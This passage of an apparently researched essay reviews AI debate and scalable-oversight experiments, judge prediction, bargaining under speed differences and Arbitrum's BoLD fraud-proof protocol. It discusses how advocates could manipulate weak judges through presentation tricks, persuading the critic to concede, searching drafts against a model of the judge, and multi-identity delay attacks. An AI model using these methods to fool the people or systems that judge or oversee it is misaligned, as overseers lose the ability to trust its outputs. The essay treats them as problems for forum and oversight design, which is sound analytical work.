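AI judges that decided alone, without instructed beliefs, had mixed results in the same debates. After reading both sides, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing. Carro and colleagues think that most of the AI judges already knew the relevant facts and had little to learn from a debate. They also tentatively suggest that debate works best when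 the gap between advocate and judge is neither very small nor very large. Their human results don't fit that idea well, because the human judges improved even though the gap was presumably widest for them.

Elasky and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, based on experiments with 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A strong model proposes a solution, the same model acting as a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Under consultancy, the judge hears only the proposer defending its own work. The gains in the table are on a 100-point score that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The last column gives the share of sampled correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself.

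| Advocates | Judge | Gain from adding a critic | Judge did its own checking (without critic → with critic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with simpler instructions) | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

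In the top three pairings, the critic outperformed the judge and the judge checked the critic's claims, so both conditions already described were met. Judges benefited mainly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the bottom two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to report the critic's objection as one more opinion. Because both conditions failed in the same pairings, we can't tell from these five pairings which mattered more.

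This suggests a modest target for the state in the electricity case. Its AI adviser would have to be better than the judges at spotting a false forecast, and the judges would have to test its objections themselves. But the critic in these experiments was always as able as the proposer, so they don't show whether a much weaker critic would find enough to object to.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. When the researchers removed them, the judges in the three successful pairings reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that replies did help when advocates learned from the judge's decisions. A deliberately weakened AI judge stayed more reliable when it heard a critic, and more reliable still when the first advocate could reply. With the reply, its accuracy came close to that of a normal judge with a critic but no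 reply. The extra exchange may matter more in training because an advocate has thousands of chances to discover what fools the judge. Two polities that meet in the same forum for decades would be more like advocates in training than advocates in a single case.

### Settling the disagreement step by step

Perhaps a weak judge shouldn't have to choose between two sophisticated arguments. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, borrowed a method from human mediation. In each round, two AI advocates look for the point their disagreement depends on, and each then keeps its own answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and the judge gives a final answer.

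The test used 620 very hard multiple-choice questions on which the two advocates had disagreed and one of them was right. The judges were two small models that scored 19.6% on their own. They scored 49.2% with ordinary debate, about the same as picking one of the two advocates' answers at random. They scored 57.0% when they read two separate arguments, with no exchange between the advocates, and 62.1% with the step-by-step method. In another comparison, using one of the two pairs of advocates, the weakest judges gained 6.3 points from switching to the step-by-step method, while stronger judges did about three points better with debate.

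These judges had little to decide, so the result need not conflict with the finding that a judge must check what it hears. The advocates reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and by the researchers' count the judge then adopted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. The judge would have scored 64.6% by always following the advocate that was better overall. The method works by letting capable advocates correct each other. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advocates are honest, and accept that a dishonest one could defeat either procedure.

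A digital polity that knows its forecasts were false has no reason to concede. It might instead persuade the state's adviser to concede, and a weak judge would then approve the result. The first half of the method looks safer for a forum. The forum could require the two sides' experts to agree on a list of the points that decide the case, as English courts already can, and leave the judges to decide those points.

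### Tricks of presentation

An advocate can also try to win without changing the evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used four short detective stories with known culprits. Two AI advocates accused different suspects, worked from the same facts and could not invent new ones. In 64 of the 68 debates, one advocate tried to exploit a weakness in human judgment by anchoring the reader on an early piece of information, reasoning fallaciously, using professional-sounding jargon, or writing longer arguments. That advocate sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

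The techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The advocate who spoke first won 67% of the time when it used a technique and 50% of the time when its opponent did. The 8.6-point effect is half that difference. Length had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, and fallacies the smallest, at 7.1. No technique's effect was significant on its own, which is unsurprising with at most about 80 judges for each.

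Two choices in the design probably made the effect larger than it would be in an ordinary debate. First, the researchers tried every manipulated debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model switched towards the manipulated side and none switched away. The 8.6 points therefore describe manipulations that had already worked on a machine. (A strong advocate would presumably test its drafts too, so this may be the right figure for the digital polity.)

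Second, the researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches, so the opponent never had a chance to point out the fallacy or translate the jargon, which is much of an opposing lawyer's job. Such a rebuttal might have helped. Only 30% of participants could say which side had used a technique, and those participants chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they answered this question after giving their verdict, and people may be more inclined to call a side manipulative once they have rejected it.

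Judges were right 63% of the time when the advocate accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when that advocate spoke second. Speaking order may not explain the difference, because the order was fixed within each story. The figures compare two pairs of stories, and the second pair may just have been harder.

Among participants who explained their decision, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. This may be the most useful finding for a forum. Liu and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove that directing people to physical evidence would help. That would be easy to test, and a forum could ask its judges to start from the meter readings.

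### Persuading the public and persuading a judge

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that AI systems are already more persuasive than very skilled humans in text conversations. Their four experiments involved 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or AI persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

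The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than that. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back after two four-hour sessions studying the AI that had beaten them, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children.

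The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. In the first experiment, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (difference 0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

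This is one of the more hopeful results for the state, because page limits and speaking times impose much the same restriction in court. But it applies to today's AI, whose advantage was largely in quantity. The restriction may help less against an AI that can find arguments no human would think of, because it could probably fit such an argument into 50 words.

These experiments did not involve judges, so applying their results to judges requires inference. Several differences should make a judge harder to persuade. The persuader in these conversations had no opponent, while a judge hears the other side. A judge can also demand the documents behind a claim and take weeks to think, and must give reasons that others can check. Knowing more about the issue may help too, since the AI's lead over humans was 5.4 points among people who knew more and 7.0 among those who knew less. The researchers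 measured changes of opinion on policy, so the results can't show whether the AI moved people towards the truth or away from it.

However, a judge has to read whatever the parties properly file, while a member of the public can lose interest and close the window. In a dispute about computer logs, an advocate can supply almost unlimited information. Legal training doesn't fully protect judges either. Liu and colleagues cite research in which trained judges showed anchoring, hindsight bias and errors in statistical reasoning.

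### When one advocate is stronger

In most of these debates, the two advocates were copies of the same model. The forum would hear advocates of unequal ability, and few experiments have tested that situation, partly because of how debates are usually measured. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), for example, measures a judge's accuracy only in debates between two identical copies of an advocate. It compares different advocates by how often each wins, which doesn't show whether the judge was right.

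Jiang and colleagues did use unequal advocates. On the questions where the two disagreed, the better one was right 64.6% of the time and the other 35.4%. The overall figures combine both groups of debates, but a weaker litigant needs to know the results for those in which the better advocate was wrong.

The closest test is *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), in which four models debated one another on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion before a weaker AI judge. When the models spoke simultaneously, each argued both sides of every question, so none could benefit from being assigned the easier side. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 about half, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash less than half. When the models took turns instead, the judge tended to favour whichever spoke second.

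Stronger advocates clearly had an advantage, but a limited one. The judge chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever argued for it, so the stronger advocate had influence mainly where the judge had no firm view. The models also won more often when they argued for what they already believed. This is mildly reassuring about the risk of deliberate lies, but much less so about the risk that a digital polity is sincerely mistaken. None of the questions had a right answer, so the experiment could not measure accuracy.

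A rough calculation shows how a stronger advocate could affect a judge's accuracy on questions that have a right answer. Suppose that a judge who hears equal advocates is right 57.6% of the time, like the human judges in the 2026 experiment, or odds of about 1.36 to 1. Suppose also that the stronger side would win 70% of evenly balanced questions, or odds of 2.33 to 1. If the two effects are independent, the judge's odds of being right are the first odds multiplied by the second when the stronger side is right, and the first divided by the second when it is wrong.

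| | Odds of a correct decision | Chance of a correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Equal advocates | 1.36 | 58% |
| Stronger side is right | 1.36 × 2.33 = 3.17 | 76% |
| Stronger side is wrong | 1.36 ÷ 2.33 = 0.58 | 37% |

If each side is in the right in 50 of 100 disputes, the judge decides about 56 correctly, almost as many as with equal advocates. But the stronger side wins about 70, so the weaker side loses nearly two-thirds of the cases it deserves to win. An experiment that reported only overall accuracy would show hardly any of this harm.

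These inputs come from different judges and different kinds of question, so the output is an illustration and could be far off. A proper experiment would not be hard to run. It would use human judges, questions with known answers, and advocates of clearly different ability. Researchers would have the stronger advocate defend the wrong answer half the time and report those cases separately. Repeating it with a wider gap in ability would show how quickly the 37% falls.

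## What if one side can predict the judges?

An advocate who knows the judge well has an advantage even over an equally skilled opponent. Suppose the digital polity has read everything the forum's judges have written and can estimate how each would react to a given paragraph. If the parties name arbitrators or can pick between forums, it could use those estimates to choose who decides. It could also test drafts on a model of the judge to choose what to argue, and use the estimates to decide when to settle.

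Each choice needs a different forecast. A party picking an arbitrator needs to know that person's general leanings, and a party deciding whether to settle needs to estimate how the whole case will end. A party choosing between drafts needs a finer forecast of how much a change of wording matters to one reader. Nearly all the published evidence is about how whole cases end.

### Old cases and open ones

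*Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues, 2016) describes a program trained on the text of the Court's judgments. It correctly identified whether the Court had found a violation 79% of the time, where guessing would have scored 50%. *Predicting the Law Area and Decisions of French Supreme Court Cases* (Şulea, Zampieri and colleagues, 2017) reports 96% on F1, a score that penalizes both false alarms and misses.

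These programs were sorting cases that judges had already decided. Most such studies take the facts from the judgment, and a judge who has decided for the applicant may well describe the facts in a way that supports that decision. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), on British employment tribunals, has the same weakness, since its facts and claims are the judges' own summaries. Accuracy also fell, from an average of 75% to between 58% and 68%, when a 2020 study by Masha Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling used older European Court cases to predict newer ones. In the same study, predicting outcomes from the judges' surnames alone was 65% accurate.

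Newer AI models haven't solved this. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 recent freedom-of-expression cases. It got 17 or 18 right, depending on its instructions, while always answering "violation" would have got 17 right. The facts again came from the judgments, and the model could have seen about half of the cases in training.

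The US Supreme Court is a better test, because researchers have forecast cases before the Court decided them. In 2002 Theodore Ruger and colleagues ran a contest between legal experts and a simple statistical model that used six facts about each case. The model got 75% of cases right and the experts 59%. In *The Predictable Court*, Stiglitz (2026) trained a language model on the Court's terms from 2010 to 2023 and tested it on the next one. It got 82% of cases right, against 76% for a website that pools human forecasts, a lead of about three cases in a term of fifty to sixty. Adam Feldman, who writes about the Court's statistics, points out that the side bringing the appeal wins at least 66% of the time, so anyone who always picked that side would do fairly well.

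In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested four language models on every case argued in the following term. Much of the models' success in predicting individual justices' votes came from expecting the Court's usual ideological line-up, and they predicted too many ideological splits in cases that the Court settled on narrow technical grounds.

The electricity case would be more like ordinary commercial litigation. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on such cases. It studied 102,721 American civil cases, forecasting at each filing whether the claimant would win, lose or settle, using only what was on the record by then. The forecasts were right 61% of the time, whereas always predicting a loss would have been right about 44% of the time. When the model gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance,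 it was right 95% to 97% of the time. But disputes over business, property and intellectual property were among the least predictable, and more information about the judge and lawyers did little to improve the forecasts in the hard cases.

A new forum between two polities would also have no past rulings to learn from. The digital polity would have to predict the judges from what they had written in earlier careers. Its forecasts would probably be poor at first and improve with every ruling.

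### Tools that lawyers already use

Lawyers have long rehearsed big cases before mock tribunals, often hiring retired judges or experienced arbitrators to hear both sides and say what persuaded them. Commercial services such as Lex Machina sell data on how judges have ruled. The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* describes its SCOTUSbot, which builds a "digital twin" of each justice from votes, speeches and writings. Neal Katyal, who argued against President Trump's tariffs at the Supreme Court, prepared with an AI model trained on 25 years of the Court's papers. Bloomberg Government's *Barrett Says Supreme Court Avoiding AI Over Security Concerns* reports that he said the model predicted the justices' questions "almost verbatim". Predicting the questions is closer to what a digital polity would want than forecasting the winner, though this is Katyal's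 own account of a case he won.

The American Arbitration Association (2026) announced its Resolution Simulator in March. One party uploads the arguments and evidence for both sides, corrects the software's summary of the issues, and receives a simulated, non-binding decision with reasons. The association's *Resolution Simulator* page gives August as the launch month and limits the tool to domestic commercial and construction disputes that arbitrators can decide on documents. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, suggests using it to test a submission. The simulator uses the same reasoning as the association's AI Arbitrator, so a party whose case is going to the AI Arbitrator could try out its arguments on a very similar system first. But the party has to write its opponent's arguments itself, and if it writes them badly, the simulated decision will overstate its chances.

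By contrast, France made it a crime in March 2019 to reuse the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. To comply with this law, *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025), a study of 18,937 child custody rulings, replaced each judge's name with a seven-letter French word before linking it to any outcome. Models of 13 individual judges did better than a general model trained on far more rulings, with an F1 of up to 92.85% against 82.63%. These were again old cases, in an area where French law gives judges unusual freedom, and most of the 13 judges sat in a single city, so some of the pattern may be local. Even so, a few hundred rulings seem to be enough to learn something about a particular judge.

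### The best of 1,000 drafts

To estimate how much a good model of the judge could help, suppose the electricity case is evenly balanced, so that an average written argument gives the digital polity a 50% chance of winning. Suppose also that the chances for different drafts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, which puts about two-thirds of them between 45% and 55%. Finally, assume that the drafts are independent of one another and that the state files an average argument.

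If the polity tests 1,000 drafts on a perfect model of the judge, the best will on average be 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. At 5 percentage points per standard deviation, that raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 66%. If the model's scores have a correlation of only 0.5 with the real judge's reactions, the gain is halved and the chance is about 58%.

| Drafts tested | Perfect model of the judge | Model correlated 0.5 with the judge |
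|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 54% |
| 100 | 63% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 58% |
| 1,000,000 | 74% | 62% |

The gain grows slowly with the number of drafts, so a good model of the judges matters more than a lot of thinking time. A party with the perfect model and 100 drafts does about as well as one with the weaker model and a million drafts.

These results depend on the assumed standard deviation of 5 points, which nobody has measured. With 2 points, the perfect model would give only 56%, and with 10 points it would give 82%. Real drafts also aren't independent, and a thousand rewordings of one idea might help only as much as a few dozen separate drafts. The forecasting studies don't show whether a model can tell which of two drafts a given judge will prefer. The closest evidence is the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, where tricks that had already worked on an AI model moved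 human verdicts by 8.6 points, so gains of that size don't seem far-fetched.

Some of the gain may be harmless, since a draft that wins by explaining the meter readings clearly also helps the judge. But a draft can also win because this judge distrusts statistics or likes short sentences, and the search works just as well for a party in the wrong. An AI judge may also be open to manipulation through what it reads. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) examines how far advocates' arguments can sway one.

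### Keeping the judge unknown

The forum could draw its judges by lot after the written arguments are in. The polity would then have to write for the average member of the pool. Suppose any two judges' reactions to the drafts have a correlation of 0.5. In a large pool, the average reaction then has a correlation of about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with the chosen judge's reaction, and the best of 1,000 drafts wins about 61% of the time instead of 66%. The draw removes the gain from one judge's quirks but not the gain from what the judges have in common, including any shared bias.

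American appeals courts already vary in how late they name the judges. Stiglitz reports that the court in Washington, D.C. names them about two months before the hearing, while three others wait until the morning of the hearing. A late draw complicates the process because someone else has to manage the case until then, and the parties must raise any conflicts of interest for the whole pool in advance. A party can also still tailor what it says at the hearing to the judges drawn, unless the hearing follows the draw very quickly.

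Larger panels offer only limited protection. If the polity can model only one of three judges, that judge has a 66% chance of voting for its best draft and the others have a 50% chance, so the polity wins a majority 58% of the time. If it can model all three and their tastes are unrelated, it can find a draft that appeals moderately to each, which raises its chance to about 64%. With nine judges, the figure is still about 63%. If the judges all have the same tastes, a panel is worse than a single judge, because three votes at 66% each produce a majority about 73% of the time. A panel is useful mainly if its members differ and at least some are hard to model.

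A limit on the number of arguments has even less effect on this problem, because the polity does its searching before it files anything. If each side may submit five arguments, the polity submits the best five of its 1,000, and even the fifth has about a 63% chance in the example. Such limits may still help a judge who would otherwise have too much to read.

Courts can also publish less about themselves. Stiglitz notes that the EU's Court of Justice issues unsigned judgments without dissents, which hides how each judge voted. That would be a reasonable rule for the forum if its judgments still gave full reasons. Publishing no reasons would also give prediction models less data, but the losing side would have nothing to check or contest.

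### Predictable law

All these defences make decisions harder to foresee, but people need to be able to foresee them. Stiglitz cites Hart, Fuller and Raz, legal philosophers who disagreed about a great deal but agreed that law must be able to guide conduct. If the state can't tell whether a treaty allows it to cut the power in an emergency, it can't obey the treaty. On the other hand, Justice Sonia Sotomayor called it "a very bad thing" when she was told of a computer system that predicted her Court's decisions with a high success rate.

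Both views make sense, because they are about different kinds of prediction. Anyone should be able to work out from the treaty and past rulings how the forum will treat a false forecast, but nobody should be able to work out that a particular judge will excuse one if the brief opens with a story about a hospital. Drawing the judge late is attractive because it hides who the judge will be and leaves the law as clear as before. Vague rulings would be a bad defence because they would obscure the law.

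Stiglitz also worries about relying too much on forecasts. Models learn from past decisions, so one built in the early 1950s would probably have predicted defeat for the families in *Brown v. Board of Education*, who persuaded the Supreme Court to end racial segregation in schools. If parties drop every case that a model predicts they will lose, courts get fewer chances to change the law. This could be a serious loss for digital minds, whose legal position would be new.

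A ban on predicting judges' decisions, like France's, seems poorly suited to disputes between a human state and a digital polity. Human police could enforce it against the state's lawyers, but the digital polity could model the judges on its own machines without anyone outside knowing.

Giving both sides equal access to a simulator of the judge looks fairer. Suppose that each side's gain from testing drafts offsets the other's. If the polity tests 1,000 drafts on a perfect model and the state files an average argument, the polity has a 66% chance of winning. If the state can test 1,000 drafts on the weaker model, the polity's chance falls to 58%. If the state gets the perfect model but has time for only 100 drafts, it falls to 54%. The forum could therefore help the slower side a lot by running one good simulator and opening it to both. But both sides would then be aiming at the judge's quirks,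 so the forum would still want to draw the judge late. It would also have to keep each party's trial runs secret from the other.

### Knowing when to settle

Equal access would also make settlements fairer. Suppose the digital polity claims $100 million and each side would spend $10 million on a trial. Half of such claims have a 30% chance of success and half have a 70% chance. The polity can tell them apart, but the state thinks they all have a 50% chance and will settle any of them for $50 million. The polity settles the weak claims for $50 million, although a trial would bring it only $20 million on average after costs. It takes the strong ones to trial, where it expects $70 million, or $60 million after costs. The state pays an average of $60 million per claim, plus its legal costs in half of them, when the claims are worth $50 million on average.

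A state that noticed the pattern would treat every offer to settle as a sign of weakness and pay less. But it might need many cases to notice, and some of its refusals would lead to trials that both sides would rather avoid. If both had the same forecast, they could settle the weak claims for about $30 million and the strong ones for about $70 million, and save the cost of every trial. The Washington appeals court began naming its judges early for a similar reason, hoping that parties would settle more often, so drawing judges late may prevent some settlements. But better forecasts may not produce many more settlements. Lera and colleagues found that settlement was most common in cases of intermediate predictability, not in the most predictable ones.

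### Spying on the other side's case

A party can also improve its forecasts by reading its opponent's files, as P&ID did with Nigeria's leaked legal documents. In 2013 Timor-Leste, a small and poor country, was in arbitration with Australia over a treaty on oil and gas in the Timor Sea. It alleged that Australian agents had bugged its cabinet offices during the treaty negotiations. That December, Australian intelligence officers searched the Canberra office of a lawyer advising Timor-Leste and took documents and electronic data, including correspondence about the arbitration.

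Two weeks later, Timor-Leste went to the International Court of Justice and asked for interim measures, temporary orders that protect the parties' positions until the final decision. Australia's attorney-general promised in writing that the government would not use the material in the arbitration. The Court gave this some weight but thought a risk remained. In March 2014 it ordered Australia, by 12 votes to 4, to keep the material under seal and make sure nobody used it to Timor-Leste's disadvantage. By 15 votes to 1, it also ordered Australia not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers. The Court thought it plausible that a state's right to prepare its case without interference follows from the equality of sovereign states. It never gave a final ruling, because Australia returned the documents in 2015 and Timor-Leste dropped the case.

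*Timor-Leste v. Australia* is encouraging for the weaker side, since the order came within three months and the larger state complied. But sealing works well for a box of papers, and it would be much harder to show that a digital polity had erased every copy of a file and everything its lawyers had learned from it. The order also dealt with material that Australia had seized, whereas a party that can predict others well enough might work out a state's lowest acceptable settlement from just its public statements, its budget and the timing of its letters. No rule against spying would cover that, so the state would have to be careful about what it revealed in public.

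## Who gains when one side thinks a thousand times faster?

A digital polity that thinks a thousand times faster than humans has far more time to prepare its case, but it may also experience each delay as a thousand times longer. A party that can't hold out will settle on bad terms, however strong its arguments are.

### The price of waiting

The economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out what patience is worth in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Two sides take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, and each refusal costs a round. Let δ₁ and δ₂ be the weights that side 1 and side 2 put on the next round relative to this one. Suppose side 1 gets a share x whenever it proposes, and side 2 gets y whenever it proposes. Side 2 will accept δ₂y today, because refusing would bring it y one round later. Side 1 therefore offers exactly that and keeps x = 1 − δ₂y. By the same reasoning,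 y = 1 − δ₁x. Solving the two equations gives

x = (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂).

With weights of 0.99 and 0.90, the patient side gets about 92% if it proposes first and 91% if it proposes second. Nobody waits in this model, because the impatient side can see what it would lose by refusing and accepts the first offer. Real negotiators don't know each other's patience so precisely, which is one reason some end up in court.

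The split depends on how much each side loses while it prepares its own next offer. Speed itself doesn't appear in the formula. When offers follow one another quickly, each side's share is roughly the other side's loss per reply divided by the sum of both losses. Suppose the state and the digital polity discount at the same rate per year of experienced time, and both need the same amount of experienced time to prepare an offer. In calendar time, the polity loses value 1,000 times faster but replies in a thousandth of the time, so the two effects cancel and the sides split the money evenly. Other assumptions give very different results.

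| How the digital polity discounts | Its share if it replies as fast as it thinks | Its share if a timetable makes both sides wait equally long |
|---|---|---|
| By experienced time | 50% | 0.1% |
| By the calendar | 99.9% | 50% |

Speed can be a huge advantage or a severe disadvantage, depending partly on the forum's timetable. The next table shows the present value of a $100 million payment to a mind that discounts by 1% for each year it experiences.

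| Wait for payment | Value at human speed | Value at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| One day | almost $100 million | $97 million |
| 30 days | $99.9 million | $44 million |
| One year | $99 million | about $4,300 |
| Four years | $96 million | less than one cent |

If the digital polity discounts the future this steeply, it will be under more pressure to settle. It would rather have $5,000 today than $100 million in a year, so a state that unlawfully cut off its power could settle the claim for almost nothing. Ordinary interest on the award wouldn't help much. To make up for a one-year wait, the forum would have to multiply the award by about 23,000, which no state would agree to.

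The polity might avoid this disadvantage. Its members may be far more patient if they never age. If the polity could borrow against its claim from a human bank at 5% a year, a guaranteed $100 million due in a year would be worth about $95 million to it now, however impatient it was. Its members could also pause until the ruling. A party that loses nothing by waiting has a weight of nearly 1, so it would get nearly everything under the formula. But a paused polity does no work and can't answer the state's filings, so some of its members would probably have to stay awake.

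If the faster polity can pause itself with little loss, delay hurts the humans more. Suppose it owes the state money for wasted generating capacity. It could drag the case out for ten years, while governments change and the engineers who remember the events retire. A forum therefore shouldn't presume which side delay hurts more. It could ask each party how waiting would harm it, and order part of the payment early once liability is clear.

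### More than anyone can read

The amount each side can write is a separate problem from patience. Suppose a digital lawyer thinks 1,000 times faster than a human and writes ten pages in each day it experiences. It would produce 10,000 pages per calendar day. A human lawyer who reads 30 pages an hour for eight hours finishes 240, so the state would need about 42 full-time readers for every digital lawyer on the other side.

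Human courts already receive AI-written documents, though on a far smaller scale. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied about 2.8 million civil cases in US federal courts from fiscal years 2008 to 2025. Plaintiffs without a lawyer filed 11.3% of the cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.9% afterwards, and their share was rising by about three percentage points a year by the end of the study period. Their filings rose from an average of 4,152 cases a quarter to 6,423. Lawyers filed slightly fewer cases than before, so the total grew by only 2.9%.

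The study can't show that AI caused the increase. Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints by plaintiffs without lawyers in two large categories of case. After adjustment for false positives, 13.9% of the freely written complaints filed since ChatGPT's release showed such signs. If AI caused the whole increase, about 35% of all recent filings without a lawyer would exist only because of AI. The two figures cover slightly different cases, though, and many people may use AI in ways that leave no trace.

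Complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more authorities than other complaints, but courts dismissed more of them (61.1% against 53.6%), and they were no more likely to win. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) adds that some filings cite cases that don't exist. Checking such a document can easily take longer than generating it, so the courts' workload has probably grown by more than 2.9%, although none of these studies measured judges' hours.

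The digital polity's filings would be harder to deal with because they would presumably be good. A court can dismiss a hopeless complaint early, but it would have to read a thousand plausible ones to the end.

### Page limits, chess clocks and deadlines

There is some evidence that a page limit can reduce the faster party's advantage. AI lost its persuasive lead over trained debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed. But a limit on argument doesn't limit evidence, so the faster party could attach a billion log entries to its fifty pages. If the forum limits evidence too, an honest party may have to leave out the entry that proves its case. A party can also get around the page limit by splitting one dispute into fifty and filing fifty pages in each.

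Many arbitration tribunals divide the hearing by chess clock. Each side gets the same number of hours, and its clock runs while its lawyers speak or question a witness. This stops a talkative party from using up the hearing, but it doesn't limit how much a party can think while the other side speaks. For every minute the state's lawyer speaks, the polity has the equivalent of about 17 hours to work out a reply.

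Setting the clocks by experienced time doesn't solve this. If the state had 30 days, the polity would have 43 minutes, but it could keep thinking while the state's clock ran, as chess players do during an opponent's turn. Those 30 days would give the polity 82 years of thinking time. The advantage disappears only if whoever speaks for the polity also has to think at human pace.

No single fixed deadline can protect both the slower side from being rushed and the faster side from a long wait. If the state needs 90 days to read the logs, the polity waits about 246 years of its own time. On the 1% assumption, the polity loses more than half the value of its claim from even a 30-day extension. But if the deadline is much shorter, the state might miss it, as Nigeria did against P&ID. The forum could at least give the state long deadlines and the polity short ones, and move on as soon as the state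 is ready.

### A dispute procedure with exact limits

Computer networks already settle some disputes under precise rules about time and money. Arbitrum processes transactions on its own computers and reports the results to the Ethereum blockchain, which holds the money. Ethereum lacks the capacity to redo all the work, so it accepts a result unless somebody challenges it. After a challenge, the parties use bisection, repeatedly halving the disputed computation until they disagree about a single step, which Ethereum checks. Like the forum in the electricity case, Ethereum judges disputes with much less computing capacity than the parties have.

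The current procedure, BoLD, has been in use since 12 February 2025. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that an attacker who got a false result accepted could steal about $10 billion.

*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) first describes the procedure it replaced, which gave each party a chess clock. Each clock had to allow at least C + D. C is the longest total time an attacker could block an honest party's messages, which the paper puts at about a week. D is the time an honest party needs to make all its moves, usually a few hours. The time allowed therefore depends on what an honest party needs in the worst case, not on how fast its opponent is. One contest could last two such periods, or about two weeks.

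The weakness was that an attacker could enter under several names. With ten names, it could have one defend a false result and nine defend the true one. The defender of the false result would face those nine before any honest party, and each of the nine would lose on purpose, as slowly as possible. Using N names causes a delay of roughly 2N periods, so ten names would cause a delay of about 20 weeks and cost the attacker ten deposits. Because of this attack, Arbitrum let only a short list of known parties take part. In a digital polity whose members can copy themselves, an attacker would have plenty of names to use.

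BoLD attaches the clocks to claims instead of parties. Anyone who submits a result must also commit to a digital fingerprint of every intermediate stage of the calculation. This leaves only one correct reply at each stage, so any honest party can continue where another left off. A claim gains time only while no rival claim contradicts it, and it wins when it has gained enough. The contest ends within two challenge periods, however many attackers there are. Under the rules Arbitrum describes, a result waits seven days for challenges, and a last-minute challenge adds seven more. The total of 14 days is equivalent to 38 years for the digital polity.

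Thinking longer gives no advantage in BoLD, because there is only one correct reply and more thought can't improve it. This depends on the kind of question, and wouldn't hold for an argument about what counts as an emergency.

The drawback of BoLD's fixed limit on delay is that an honest party must answer every false claim at the same time, so its work grows in proportion to the number of attacks. The rival protocol Cartesi runs a knockout tournament, in which the honest party's work grows only with the logarithm of that number, but it takes longer. Alvarez and colleagues calculate that eight false claims could keep a one-level tournament going for five weeks, compared with two weeks for BoLD, and a two-level tournament going for 16 weeks. The state might prefer the tournament if it is short of engineers, while a digital polity that wants to avoid long delays would prefer BoLD.

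Deposits discourage false claims because losers forfeit them and honest parties get theirs back. Arbitrum recommended a deposit of 3,600 ether (Ethereum's currency) for proposing a result, worth about $9 million in late 2024, and further deposits of 555 and 79 ether for disputing it at two finer levels of detail. It based the first deposit on the harm caused by delay. The network held $3.4 billion, and at a 5% annual return, locking that money up for an extra week would cost its owners about $3.3 million.

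By Arbitrum's figures, an attacker has to spend $6.46 for every dollar the defence costs. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 would be safer, but opening a challenge would then require a deposit of a million ether, or $2.56 billion. The deposit rises so steeply because each level of detail needs its own safety margin on top of the one below. With three levels, doubling the ratio multiplies the largest deposit by about eight.

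Another option is to require a larger deposit for each successive claim about a result. If the first claim needs a deposit of S, the second 2S and so on, N false claims cost N(N+1)/2 × S, while the honest side pays at most (N+1) × S. A hundred false claims would therefore cost 5,050S, and the honest side would pay at most 101S. Alvarez and colleagues think this is practical with one or two levels, but probably not with more. A forum could put a similar charge on repeated filings, though an honest polity with a hundred real grievances would also have to pay it.

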